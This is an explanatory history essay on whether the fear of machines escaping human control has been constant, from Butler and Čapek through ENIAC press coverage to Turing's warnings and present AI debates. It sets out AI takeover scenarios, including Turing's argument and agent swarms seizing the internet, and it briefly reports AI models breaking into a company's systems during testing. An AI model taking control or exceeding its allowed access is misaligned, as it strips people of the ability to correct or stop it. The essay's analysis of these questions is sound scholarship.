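# Has the fear of losing control to machines been constant since the first computers, and what would follow if it had?

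## What does it mean to say that the fear has been constant?

The fear of losing control to machines is the worry that people will build automatic machines that they then can't correct, stop or redirect. Mathematicians who helped found computing voiced it around 1950, and the heads of AI companies voice it now. People argue over whether it stayed constant in between because they use the answer to argue about how dangerous present AI is.

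On 15 May 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing said in a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, *Can digital computers think?*, that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do ..." On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that discussed swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Within six to twelve months, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet".

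Some people find the likeness between early and current warnings reassuring. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes on industrial society, argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that since the First World War the Western public has always feared that some technology was about to end civilisation, and that AI is merely the latest. The likeness makes other people worry more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey guided by over 100 experts, also trace the concern to Turing and to two other mathematicians, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, but they add that recent gains in what AI can do have revived it. Their account is compatible with the view that the first warnings described a real problem, though no machine could yet cause it.

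Both camps tend to rely on the claim that fear of losing control to machines has been present since the first computers, at much the same level and in much the same form. This combines several claims that need different evidence.

### The machines

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on, so its users change its task by loading new instructions instead of rewiring it. The first to run was a small test machine at the University of Manchester, in June 1948. Turing stressed that such a machine is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it can imitate any other machine that takes in data and prints out results. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. He guessed that this would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as Manchester's and admitted that nobody knew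 how to write the program.

A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so nobody specifies in advance everything it will do. In 1951, when such machines were still a proposal, Turing expected that programming a machine to think would resemble teaching, and he told his listeners that very little research had gone into it. By the mid-1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a program that got better at draughts as it played. Today's chatbots and agents are much larger learning machines, and Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training will produce.

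Capability means what machines can do at a given time, as distinct from what people say about them. In 1951 the two differed greatly. A mathematician planned each calculation step by step, and the computer carried it out.

### Loss of control, and four fears that resemble it

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect a machine, or a system of machines, whose actions matter to them. Published definitions agree on this core but differ on how hard it must be to regain control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise refers to "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found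 no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, does not imply that the loss is irreversible. Stix and colleagues suggest three grades instead. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

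The history of the fear depends a good deal on how one defines loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability through AI far below superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks), so the paper concludes that the potential for loss of control has "existed for a long time". On this definition, a worried person in 1951 and a worried person in 2026 both feared something possible in their own day. On the strict grade of Stix and colleagues, nobody has ever seen a loss of control. A definition based on correcting, stopping and redirecting machines falls between these. It requires that people have actually lost the means to intervene, but the loss need not be catastrophic or permanent.

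The fear of losing control to machines usually appears alongside other fears. One sentence in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute's campaign against superintelligence, lists economic displacement, loss of civil liberties, erosion of dignity and of human control, national security risks and human extinction. Most of these can happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner tells it to do.

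The fear of losing jobs is the plainest example of a fear that doesn't depend on machines escaping control. Workers can lose their wages to machines that do exactly what the factory owner wants. Surveillance is similar, because a machine that obeys the watcher better is worse for the people being watched. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes a 1950 warning from Wiener, who was thinking of obedient machines, that some people might use machines "helpless by themselves" as a way "to increase their control over the rest of the race". Dehumanisation, the sense that machines diminish people or reduce them to parts, doesn't require escape either. Turing remarked that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the power to switch the machines off. People have also feared weapons under human control, such as aircraft whose pilots follow orders. Landau-Taylor quotes Stanley Baldwin,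 the former prime minister, telling the British parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war.

These categories overlap. An autonomous weapon that nobody can recall falls under both war and loss of control. A society can also lose control without any machine rebelling, if it hands its work and decisions to machines until it can no longer take them back. The Singapore Consensus counts giving up control passively in this way as loss of control, while Bengio and colleagues cover most of it in a separate chapter on human autonomy. The useful test is whether people could still intervene if they chose to. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) sorts present doomsday scenarios into AI that controls people and AI in the hands of a rogue state or other bad actors. By this test, a weapon that a rogue state fully commands is misuse.

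If we define the fear too loosely, we will miscount the people who have it. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 73% of Americans supported robust regulation of AI, but someone who worries only about her job could be among them. The 64% who said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable come closer to expressing a fear of losing control, though "safe" could also cover many other worries.

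### Public fear and expert warning

Public fear is the worry expressed in newspapers, fiction and opinion surveys. In an expert warning, someone who understands the machines gives reasons to think that people could lose control of them in a specific way.

Experts and the public can each hold a fear that the other does not share. Landau-Taylor's example is the nineteenth-century "coal question", which intellectuals commonly discussed as a threat to industrial civilisation while the public barely noticed that coal might run out. On a related question in 1951, according to Turing, the man in the street thought computers were a sort of brain, while most scientists were contemptuous of the idea. We therefore cannot infer public fear from a mathematician's famous sentence, or agreement among people who understood the machines from alarmed headlines.

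Expert warnings can also be wrong. Three days after Amodei's essay, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that other experts doubted whether such a takeover was feasible. And warnings change as they spread. In Landau-Taylor's account of how the idea of an apocalypse catches on, careful writers describe a possible disaster and state their assumptions, and then activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. The version a survey respondent hears may be very different from what an expert wrote.

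Many experts also give conditional warnings that harm will follow if machines reach a certain capability. For example, Good argued in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Such a warning can't be tested until the machine exists. Landau-Taylor rightly points out that writers who speak only of possible scenarios "are never publicly proven wrong". But decades of waiting don't show whether an untested warning is right or wrong.

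Amodei's warning covers a specific period, March to September 2027, which is six to twelve months after the essay. But as ABC News reports it, the danger also depends on companies failing to spend more time on safeguards. If the internet is still under human control at the end of 2027, that alone won't show whether the fear was misplaced or the safeguards worked.

### Four senses of "constant"

The constancy claim splits into four:

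- **Presence.** In every period since the first computers, somebody has voiced the fear.
- **Level.** The amount of fear, such as the share of people who report it or the share of articles that express it, has stayed about the same.
- **Content.** People have feared the same outcome, arriving by the same route.
- **Unresponsiveness.** The fear does not rise or fall with what machines can do.

Presence is the easiest to establish and the least informative. One anxious writer per decade is enough.

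An invented example shows that some of the four can hold when others don't. Suppose a country's pollsters ask every twenty years, from 1950 to 2010, whether people worry about losing control to machines, and what they picture when they do. The share who worry is 30%, 10%, 30%, then 10%. It rises whenever a successful robot film has just come out, while machines improve steadily throughout. The worried always picture a machine that will not let anyone switch it off. In this country presence, content and unresponsiveness hold, but level does not. Now suppose instead that the share is 20% in every poll, but the worried picture a metal giant in 1950 and a program copying itself from computer to computer in 2010. In that case level holds, but content does not.

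The senses of "constant" are partly related. If fear stays level while machines improve a great deal, it can hardly depend on how capable they are, unless something else, such as growing familiarity, reduces the fear about as much as rising capability increases it.

Real claims about the history mix these senses of "constant" in ways that are easy to miss. Landau-Taylor's essay argues that fear of technological doom in general has been constant, but that its content keeps changing, from bombers to radiation to overpopulation to global warming, with each holding attention for some twenty or thirty years. On this account, popular fear of an AI apocalypse became mainstream only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Citing the essay to show that the public has always been this afraid of machines therefore reverses its argument.

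Amodei thinks that AI "doomerism" peaked between 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). This is only one executive's impression, but if he is right, fear fell for a while even as models kept improving. Turing said that people do not worry about pigs or rats overtaking them because they have lived with both for so long without seeing their intelligence increase much. His reasoning suggests that fear should instead grow as machines visibly improve.

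### What people infer from it

The debunking argument holds that a belief deserves no trust if its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true, and that fear of machines comes from old stories and would exist whatever machines could do. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes close to this argument, suggesting that fiction fundamentally shapes ideas about AI and comparing them with earlier fears over steam engines and nuclear energy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the idea of a robot takeover is older than computers and raises the question whether the present concern is "just a narrative". Of the four senses, the argument depends most on unresponsiveness and gets very little support from presence alone.

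The track-record argument holds that a warning is probably wrong because earlier warnings like it were wrong. It depends on the earlier warnings being similar in content to the present one, and on their having been wrong rather than untested. It also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Landau-Taylor's class includes every popular prediction of technological apocalypse since 1918, and even he grants that each prediction must be evaluated on its technical merits.

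A rival to both readings is that the fear may be constant because its cause is constant and real. Villagers on the slopes of a volcano worry in every generation, mainly because it could erupt and not because of folklore. For computers, the most likely candidate for such a cause is one Turing described, that a machine carries out its orders but the people who give them need not know what will follow. This was true of the computer at Manchester and is still true of systems that learn from data. The claim by Chin and colleagues that the potential for losing control is old fits this reading well. But the possible effects of a misjudged order have grown, from a wrong column of figures to the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI's models carried out during testing in the summer of 2026.

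The rival reading also has a difficulty, because if the danger grows with the machines' capability, a fear that had stayed level since 1951 would have been too great then or would be too small now.

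## Did the fear begin with the first computers?

No, the idea that machines might come to rule the people who build them is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. One of the first writers to develop it was thinking of steam engines. When the public learned of the computer in 1946, newspapers mostly marvelled at it. Talk of machines taking over followed within a few years, usually alongside worries about jobs.

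### An argument about steam engines

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter from someone who signed himself "Cellarius". He was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who was farming sheep in the colony and who later became a novelist. Butler had read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it appeared, and in *Darwin Among the Machines*, his letter to The Press, he applied evolution to engines. His argument has five steps:

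1. Machines evolve. From the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, they have changed much faster than animals or plants.
2. People do the breeding. They keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness does for machines what natural selection does for living things.
3. With each improvement, people give machines more power to run and regulate themselves. Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect has done for humans.
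4. People and machines come to depend on each other. Machines need people to fuel, mend and make them, but every day more people spend their working lives doing so.
5. Mastery passes to the machines. People end up like horses and dogs, kindly treated by a superior race that still needs them.

Butler concluded that people should declare "war to the death" on machines and destroy every one immediately. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, their objection proved that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

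The doubtful step in Butler's argument is from breeding machines to being mastered by them. Farmers who breed dogs for usefulness get obedient dogs, and on Butler's own account people choose machines for usefulness too. In his *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country that has banned machinery, the answer is that the useful machines are the ones people can't bring themselves to give up. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a review of early writing on self-reproducing machines, highlights a passage in which machines live on their makers like parasites, preying on people's taste for material comfort. The machines don't need to want anything for this to happen, because people put money and labour into improving them in the belief that doing so serves their own interests.

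In the novel, Butler also answered the objection that machines can't reproduce. He argued that a flower still reproduces even though it relies on a bee to carry its pollen, and that nearly all machines are made with the help of other machines.

The end of the 1863 letter is weaker, because it confuses what people can't do with what they can't do without ruin. Anyone could stop a particular steam engine by letting its fire go out. Victorian Britain could not have stopped all its engines without ruin, so it did depend on them. But it had not lost control of them, because the owners still decided what each engine did and could change their minds.

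### Was Butler serious?

In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, Butler called the theory that machines would supplant humans "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He was writing because some critics had taken the chapters on machines in his novel *Erewhon* as a joke at the expense of the *Origin*. He said his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. He wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd conclusion plausible. In the *Preface to Second Edition* of the novel, he hinted at this target publicly without naming the book.

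The tone of the writing supports him. The 1863 letter mentions a "fertile union between two steam engines". In *Erewhon* the citizens destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They choose that period after arguing at length about whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen.

Butler did have a motive for telling Darwin this, because he admired Darwin and feared he had offended him. But he had also argued more than one side of such questions before. In 1862, according to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he published a dialogue in which one character defended Darwin's theory and another attacked it. In 1865 he wrote a second letter about machines to the same newspaper, treating them as extensions of the human body that make people more capable. Taylor and Dorin think he struggled with the subject all his life, and they take the fears in the novel to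 be his own, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Darwin. He was probably trying out an idea that interested him.

So although Butler made the argument in 1863, his writing is poor evidence that anyone was frightened. Some later readers were less detached. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, and Turing cited *Erewhon* in 1951 when he discussed machines taking control.

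### Robots before computers

The best-known machine revolt of the period is in *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that was published in 1920 and first staged in 1921. The play gave English the word "robot". Čapek's robots are made of artificial living matter and look human. A factory makes them as cheap workers, and robots do most of the work there too. One of the factory's scientists experiments with giving them feelings such as pain and irritability, and they later come to despise their masters and revolt. The besieged humans have only one thing to bargain with, the secret formula needed to make more robots.

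Čapek's humans lose control because someone changes a design without foreseeing the effects. In Butler's account, by contrast, people slide into dependence over generations while every machine works as its owner wishes. Čapek's play is also about labour. Factory owners created the robots to save on wages, and an audience in 1921 could easily have seen them as workers in revolt.

Taylor and Dorin trace the theme through more than a dozen works from 1863 to 1955. They find that the most prominent fear is that machines will displace humans as the dominant intelligent species, and that most of the writers thought machines would inevitably evolve to be ever more intelligent. Apart from Čapek, hardly any of the writers considered how people might keep control of the machines' reproduction.

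The works differ in how things go wrong. In Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people living underground grow too feeble to manage without the worldwide machine that cares for them, and disaster comes when its repair system breaks down. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines design their own offspring. They also do so in John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), some thirty years before Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines. Campbell's humans get on well with their machines, but invaders from another solar system wipe the humans out. In his later story *The Machine* (1935), a thinking machine sees that its care is making people helpless and leaves the planet for their sake.

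Scientists took up the subject too. In 1929 J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer, pictured people replacing parts of their bodies with machinery. He saw the hatred that mechanisation had already aroused as an obstacle to progress. He didn't share that hatred, but he evidently thought it was widespread.

This collection shows that writers had imagined people gradually coming to depend on machines, machines revolting and machines improving themselves before anyone had built an electronic computer. It can't show how common the fear was, because Taylor and Dorin looked for works, mainly in English, about machines that reproduce and evolve, and such works tend to be about machines getting the upper hand. Taylor and Dorin also acknowledge a possible bias towards gloomy futures.

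This helps the debunking argument somewhat, because people imagined being ruled by thinking machines before any existed. But the stories had some basis in fact. Factories were already using machines to make machines, and Butler extended that trend. He also said that machines would depend entirely on people until they developed reproductive organs of their own.

The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, don't belong in this history, although people often start it with them. Taylor and Dorin describe labour conditions as a driving concern of the movement. The Luddites objected to machines that did what the mill owners wanted. Cellarius also wanted to smash machines, but because he feared what they would become. Decent pay and conditions would have settled much of the Luddites' complaint, but Cellarius already expected machines to treat people well, so good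 treatment would not have reassured him.

### The "giant brain" of 1946

ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) was a 30-ton calculating machine with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built it for the US Army to produce tables for aiming artillery. They finished it too late for the Second World War and showed it to reporters on 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button, and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to land. A person with a desk calculator needed about three days for the same calculation.

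Several leading scientists had thought the ENIAC project a waste of public money, and the school already wanted funds for a successor. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) describes the dramatic demonstration as a way to answer the critics and win over taxpayers.

C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, studied how the press described ENIAC. She analysed the nouns, adjectives and verbs used for it in the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness. Martin argues that such headlines shaped public ideas of computers for decades, raising expectations "and even fear".

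Her examples support the expectations much better than the fear. None of the qualities on her list is a danger, and none of the 36 headlines she prints describes a machine that people can't stop or correct. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", and the *Boston Post* announced "Great Possibilities for Mankind". The *New York Post* joked that ENIAC wouldn't mind the baby yet. The *Los Alamos Times* used the most sinister phrase, "a mathematical Frankenstein", but the writer was admiring ENIAC's speed and freedom from human error. One Philadelphia paper said that ENIAC did the work of 20,000 people, which might have given clerks mixed feelings.

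The photographs may have been more unsettling than the words. Newspapers passed over the group portrait of the eight men responsible for ENIAC and printed pictures of a huge room of wires and lights with small people in it. Martin thinks the people looked as though they were serving the machine, as in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927).

The study has other limits. Martin doesn't report how many headlines fell into each category. Her articles came from court papers, held among the personal papers of two computer pioneers, from a dispute between the companies Sperry Rand and Honeywell. She assumes these articles were typical of the national press. She has no evidence of what readers thought in 1946, and the earliest opinion survey she cites is from 1963.

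Reading only the headlines can also mislead, because the cautions were further down. In February 1946 the *New York Journal-American* ran the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", but the article under it reported the War Department's warning that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* much the same that day. In October he explained to a schoolchild that a calculating machine can only do arithmetic, so a person must first work out which arithmetic it should do.

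### "Electronic brain" in Britain

On 31 October 1946 Admiral Lord Mountbatten, the wartime Allied commander in South East Asia and a trained wireless specialist, spoke at a dinner of radio engineers in London. The BBC broadcast the speech live to the forces and later replayed it at home and overseas. Mountbatten announced that an "electronic brain" was coming that would do for machinery what the automatic part of the human brain does for breathing and walking. He said engineers were already designing machines that would exercise choice and judgement, and that one might even play "a rather mediocre game of chess".

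The full text of Mountbatten's speech, in the British Institution of Radio Engineers' *On Coming of Age* (1946), does not support historians of AI who sometimes place it at the start of the modern scare. Mountbatten expected the electronic brain to keep machinery in line with directions "given to it by man", and he promised that "even at a distance it will obey its orders". He was worried about people instead. He said the industrial revolution had released forces before humanity had the conscience to direct them for its own benefit, and that if this happened again "only disaster can result". He blamed scientists who disclaimed responsibility for what others did with their inventions.

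Newspapers reported the marvels but softened the warning. The Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946) kept the promise of obedience and the appeal to scientists' responsibility but left out the sentence about disaster. So did *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), published on 4 November in The Press, the Christchurch newspaper that had printed Butler's letter 83 years earlier. Neither report mentions any danger of machines getting out of control.

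The phrase "electronic brain" annoyed at least one expert. Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician and physicist, had tried out ENIAC in Philadelphia and described it soberly in *Nature* on 12 October 1946. On 1 November *The Times* published an article headed "An Electronic Brain". Martin traces the article to Hartree's piece, though the date suggests that Mountbatten's speech the night before had more to do with it. Hartree immediately wrote to the editor to object, and *The Times* printed his letter the following week under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

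Hartree's complaint was partly about accuracy and partly about politics. A newspaper article that November quoted a remark that the fashion for decrying human reason "is a path which leads straight to Nazism". Martin attributes the remark to Turing, but it fits his views badly. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, a study of the disputes between Turing and Hartree from 1946 to 1951, Gonçalves contrasts it with Turing's position, which suggests that it was Hartree's. If so, Hartree, a leading sceptic about thinking machines, feared that people who overrated machines would come to undervalue human judgement.

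Scientists as well as headline writers compared computers to brains. In *Brains, tortoises and octopuses*, Jones describes how BBC radio in the decade after the war discussed computers together with research on the electrical activity of living brains. Scientists in both fields were asking whether the comparison held.

### When the alarm appeared

Most of the frightening quotations from this period come from one Oxford University Press blog post, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, which collects newspaper lines from the late 1940s and early 1950s. These writers explicitly feared losing control to machines. They predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and that humans would be "degenerate serfs" or even go extinct, the "victims of their own brain products".

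But the post doesn't name the newspapers or date these lines, so readers can't tell whether they came from a national daily or a local columnist, or from 1946 or 1952. Only one can be dated by the event it describes. When the National Physical Laboratory showed off a pilot model of the ACE, the computer Turing had designed, in late 1950, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". The lines were chosen to show how closely the early coverage resembled the alarm of 2017. The post also includes some enthusiasm: Maurice Wilkes, who built the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, hoped it might solve philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind.

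The reports that have dates suggest that the alarm grew after the first announcements. In late 1946 the American newspapers in Martin's collection treated the British plans as a race, with headlines about a robot that would out-think the American type. By 1949 editors were correcting the impression, which they assumed their readers had, that the machines could think for themselves. In July The Spectator (1949) reassured its readers that Wilkes's machine "is not a mechanical brain", and in September the American magazine Science News (1949) ran an article titled *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think*.

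The fear had reached one of America's most popular weeklies by 18 February 1950, when the Saturday Evening Post published *You're Not Very Smart After All*. The article quoted mathematicians and computer scientists who worried that robots might go "insane", or that a Hitler or a Stalin might use them to dominate the world. Only the first worry is about losing control to machines, since a dictator would need robots that obey. The article also reported that the men who built the robots "do not share these terrors" and expected the machines to create hundreds of thousands of jobs.

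The coverage of February 1946 contained very little fear of machines taking over, but the fear was explicit in the *Post* in 1950, so it is hard to call its level constant even over those four years. A few articles can't measure that level, though, and British and American papers may have differed.

### Calming the public

The first popular book on computers was *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) by Edmund Berkeley, an American computer consultant. Berkeley was enthusiastic about the machines and hoped they would relieve people of as much mental work as printing had relieved them of writing. But he also devoted a chapter to how society might control them. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *We Have Never Been Digital* (Communications of the ACM), finds that Berkeley's wider hopes and concerns have aged far better than his descriptions of relays and tubes. Berkeley foresaw automatic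 translation, dictation machines and lawnmowers that steer themselves. Haigh also quotes Berkeley's personal worry about what he would do when a robot had made the skills he had spent years acquiring worthless.

Most people seem to have worried about computers in the 1950s, judging by the concerns computer companies felt they had to answer. In IBM's archives, the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about fear of computers. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that he traces much of the anxiety to the arrival of efficiency experts, who asked office workers to explain the dullest parts of their jobs while managers promised that nobody would be fired. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that.

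The industry responded with a publicity campaign that included testimony before Congress. Ensmenger, in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, describes one product of the campaign, the romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957), which IBM partly sponsored. Katharine Hepburn plays the head of a broadcaster's reference library, and Spencer Tracy plays the efficiency expert who brings in a computer. The computer malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and someone fixes it with a bobby pin. The film left audiences with the idea that computers were useful but rather stupid servants.

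Jobs were the main subject, but IBM also had to answer the larger fear. From the early 1950s, Ensmenger writes, the company worked to persuade the public that computers were not about "to take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants". IBM would not have spent money denying an idea that nobody had heard, so this is some evidence that the fear of takeover was circulating, though it doesn't show how many people took it seriously.

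IBM wanted to sell computers to firms whose staff dreaded them, so it would have called the machines harmless servants whether or not they were safe. Its reassurance is therefore not independent evidence of their safety. Manufacturers could sound quite different when they spoke to customers and investors. In 1961 the president of Remington Rand, another computer maker, repeated the boast that one top American physicist with a large computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers.

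The early effect on jobs was milder than people had feared. Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies, which followed 2,800 employees whose work a large new computer had affected. Only nine were laid off. He thinks the figure makes the companies look better than it should, because some moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

### What the machines could do

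The newspapers were right that ENIAC was fast, since it could calculate a shell's path faster than the shell could fly, but they were wrong to treat speed as thought. Somebody had to break each problem down into arithmetic, and then people set ENIAC's 6,000 switches by hand. For machines of that generation, the "choice and judgement" that Mountbatten described could mean no more than selecting the next step based on a result they had just calculated.

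There were also few machines to fear. Martin notes that ENIAC was the only general-purpose electronic computer in full operation in the United States until 1950. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, no American company had yet used a computer for office work in 1953, though a business systems specialist was already comparing the changes ahead with the invention of printing. Most companies that bought one in the following years got little more than a faster payroll. None of these machines could act outside the job its operators gave it, resist correction or keep itself running, and people could stop any of them by cutting the power.

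Hartree and Mauchly were therefore right about the computers of their day, and the writer who foresaw "the monster in control" was wrong if he meant those machines. If he meant later ones, his warning was conditional, and evidence from the computers of 1950 could neither confirm nor refute it.

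## What did Turing and Wiener warn of, and how were they answered?

Turing warned that machines might come to think better than people and then take control. Norbert Wiener warned that a machine could do terrible damage without being cleverer than people, if it pursued a badly stated aim faster than they could react. Most of Turing's critics answered that machines would never really think. Wiener's best-informed critic, Arthur Samuel, answered that a machine has no will of its own, which was true but did not refute most of Wiener's argument.

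### Turing's two talks

Turing's BBC talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, mostly argued that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call a digital computer a brain. He raised the danger of machines becoming more intelligent than people only when explaining why so many people dislike that idea. Even if people kept thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would still have to live with being less intelligent than the machines. He thought this danger "much closer" than the theoretical one that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

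Turing's timescale for the danger was very loose. He said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium", and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote". That leaves until about 2951, so nobody can yet say that the forecast failed. He was much more precise about machines that could pass for people in conversation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes. He did not predict that machines would take control by 2000, though the two forecasts are easy to confuse.

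He predicted the takeover itself in *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, which dates from about 1951 and which he gave as a talk in Manchester, according to *A full listing of Turing's papers*. He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were a real possibility. Together with the plan for learning machines in his 1950 paper, the reasoning runs like this:

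1. People build machines that learn. Turing wanted to start with a simple "child machine" and educate it, keeping the changes that helped. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter could speed up the selection.
2. The machines overtake their teachers. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".
3. The machines do not die, so presumably they need never lose what they have learned.
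4. They talk to one another, which sharpens their wits further without human help.
5. "At some stage therefore" people should expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

The argument is weakest at the "therefore", because the first four steps make it plausible that machines would become far more intelligent than people, but intelligence alone would not put them in charge. Turing did not say what the machines would be trying to do, or how they would get money, weapons or their own power supply. His only hint is the mention of Butler, who imagined humans losing their mastery because they depend on machines too much to give them up. That would explain how machines could take control even if the power switch still worked, but Turing left his listeners to work this out.

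### The answers to Turing

By then Turing had been arguing with critics in public for two years. On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a London lecture against the idea of thinking machines. *The Times* picked out his claim that no machine could write a sonnet or a concerto from emotions it had felt. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He thought the comparison with sonnets a little unfair, because another machine would be the best audience for a sonnet written by a machine.

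Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, then wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He added that even materialists would have to guard against hostile machines, as the people in Butler's novel did. The *British Medical Journal*, which printed Jefferson's lecture, wrote that Turing had probably not meant the remark about sonnets too seriously. Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm the dispute by suggesting that people first ask whether a machine could imitate anything that deserves the name of thought and, if so, how much.

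If Jefferson was right that machines can't think, they couldn't outthink anybody and there was no danger. But he gave people no reason to feel safe if he was wrong. Trethowan did take that possibility seriously, so he wanted the research disowned.

In his 1950 paper, Turing had already described a reaction of this kind, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection. The objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe they are impossible. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most people who consider the subject, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do. He didn't think it needed refuting, so he offered consolation instead and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

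### Was Turing joking?

Because of jokes like this one, scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remarks on machines taking control. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's writings, wrote in 2004 that these passages were no doubt "comic-strip stuff".

Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads Turing's remarks as "gentle mockery" with a serious edge. In her account, he was making fun of newspapers that expressed terror of electronic brains in the mid-1940s. She thinks history is repeating itself with "AI panic", her term for the fear of out-of-control AI. This is a version of the claim that the fear has been constant, but its starting point is doubtful because the reports dated 1946 mostly express wonder at the machines.

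The philosopher Bernardo Gonçalves reads Turing's jokes as satire with a serious point. He shows that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, which would be odd if he were only joking. Gonçalves thinks the satire was aimed at people who assumed their own superiority, above all intellectuals in powerful positions.

According to The Aperiodical, no recording of Turing's voice survives, so nobody can settle the matter by listening to him. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Gandy also called the paper "propaganda", meaning that Turing wrote it to make philosophers and scientists take intelligent machines seriously, and that purpose gave Turing good reason to be funny.

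The wording of Turing's BBC talk counts against reading it as mockery of the fear. Proudfoot quotes the line about the pig and the rat as a dry reply to alarmed newspapers that had protested at his remarks in *The Times*, although he made those remarks two years before the talk. In the talk, Turing follows the comparison by saying that the danger from machines is closer, so it doesn't end in reassurance. Proudfoot leaves out that conclusion and the remark about anxiety.

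Gonçalves makes a good case that Turing was serious, but is less convincing about who Turing's target was. In a February 1947 lecture that supports Gonçalves's view, Turing said that the "masters" who planned the computer's work might lose their jobs to it, and might protect themselves by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". By 1951, however, he thought that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In the BBC talk he said that people would feel humbled "as a species". Gonçalves also thinks Turing hoped that intelligent machines would spread power more evenly, but in the passages on the future Turing speaks of machines taking control and doesn't mention anyone sharing it.

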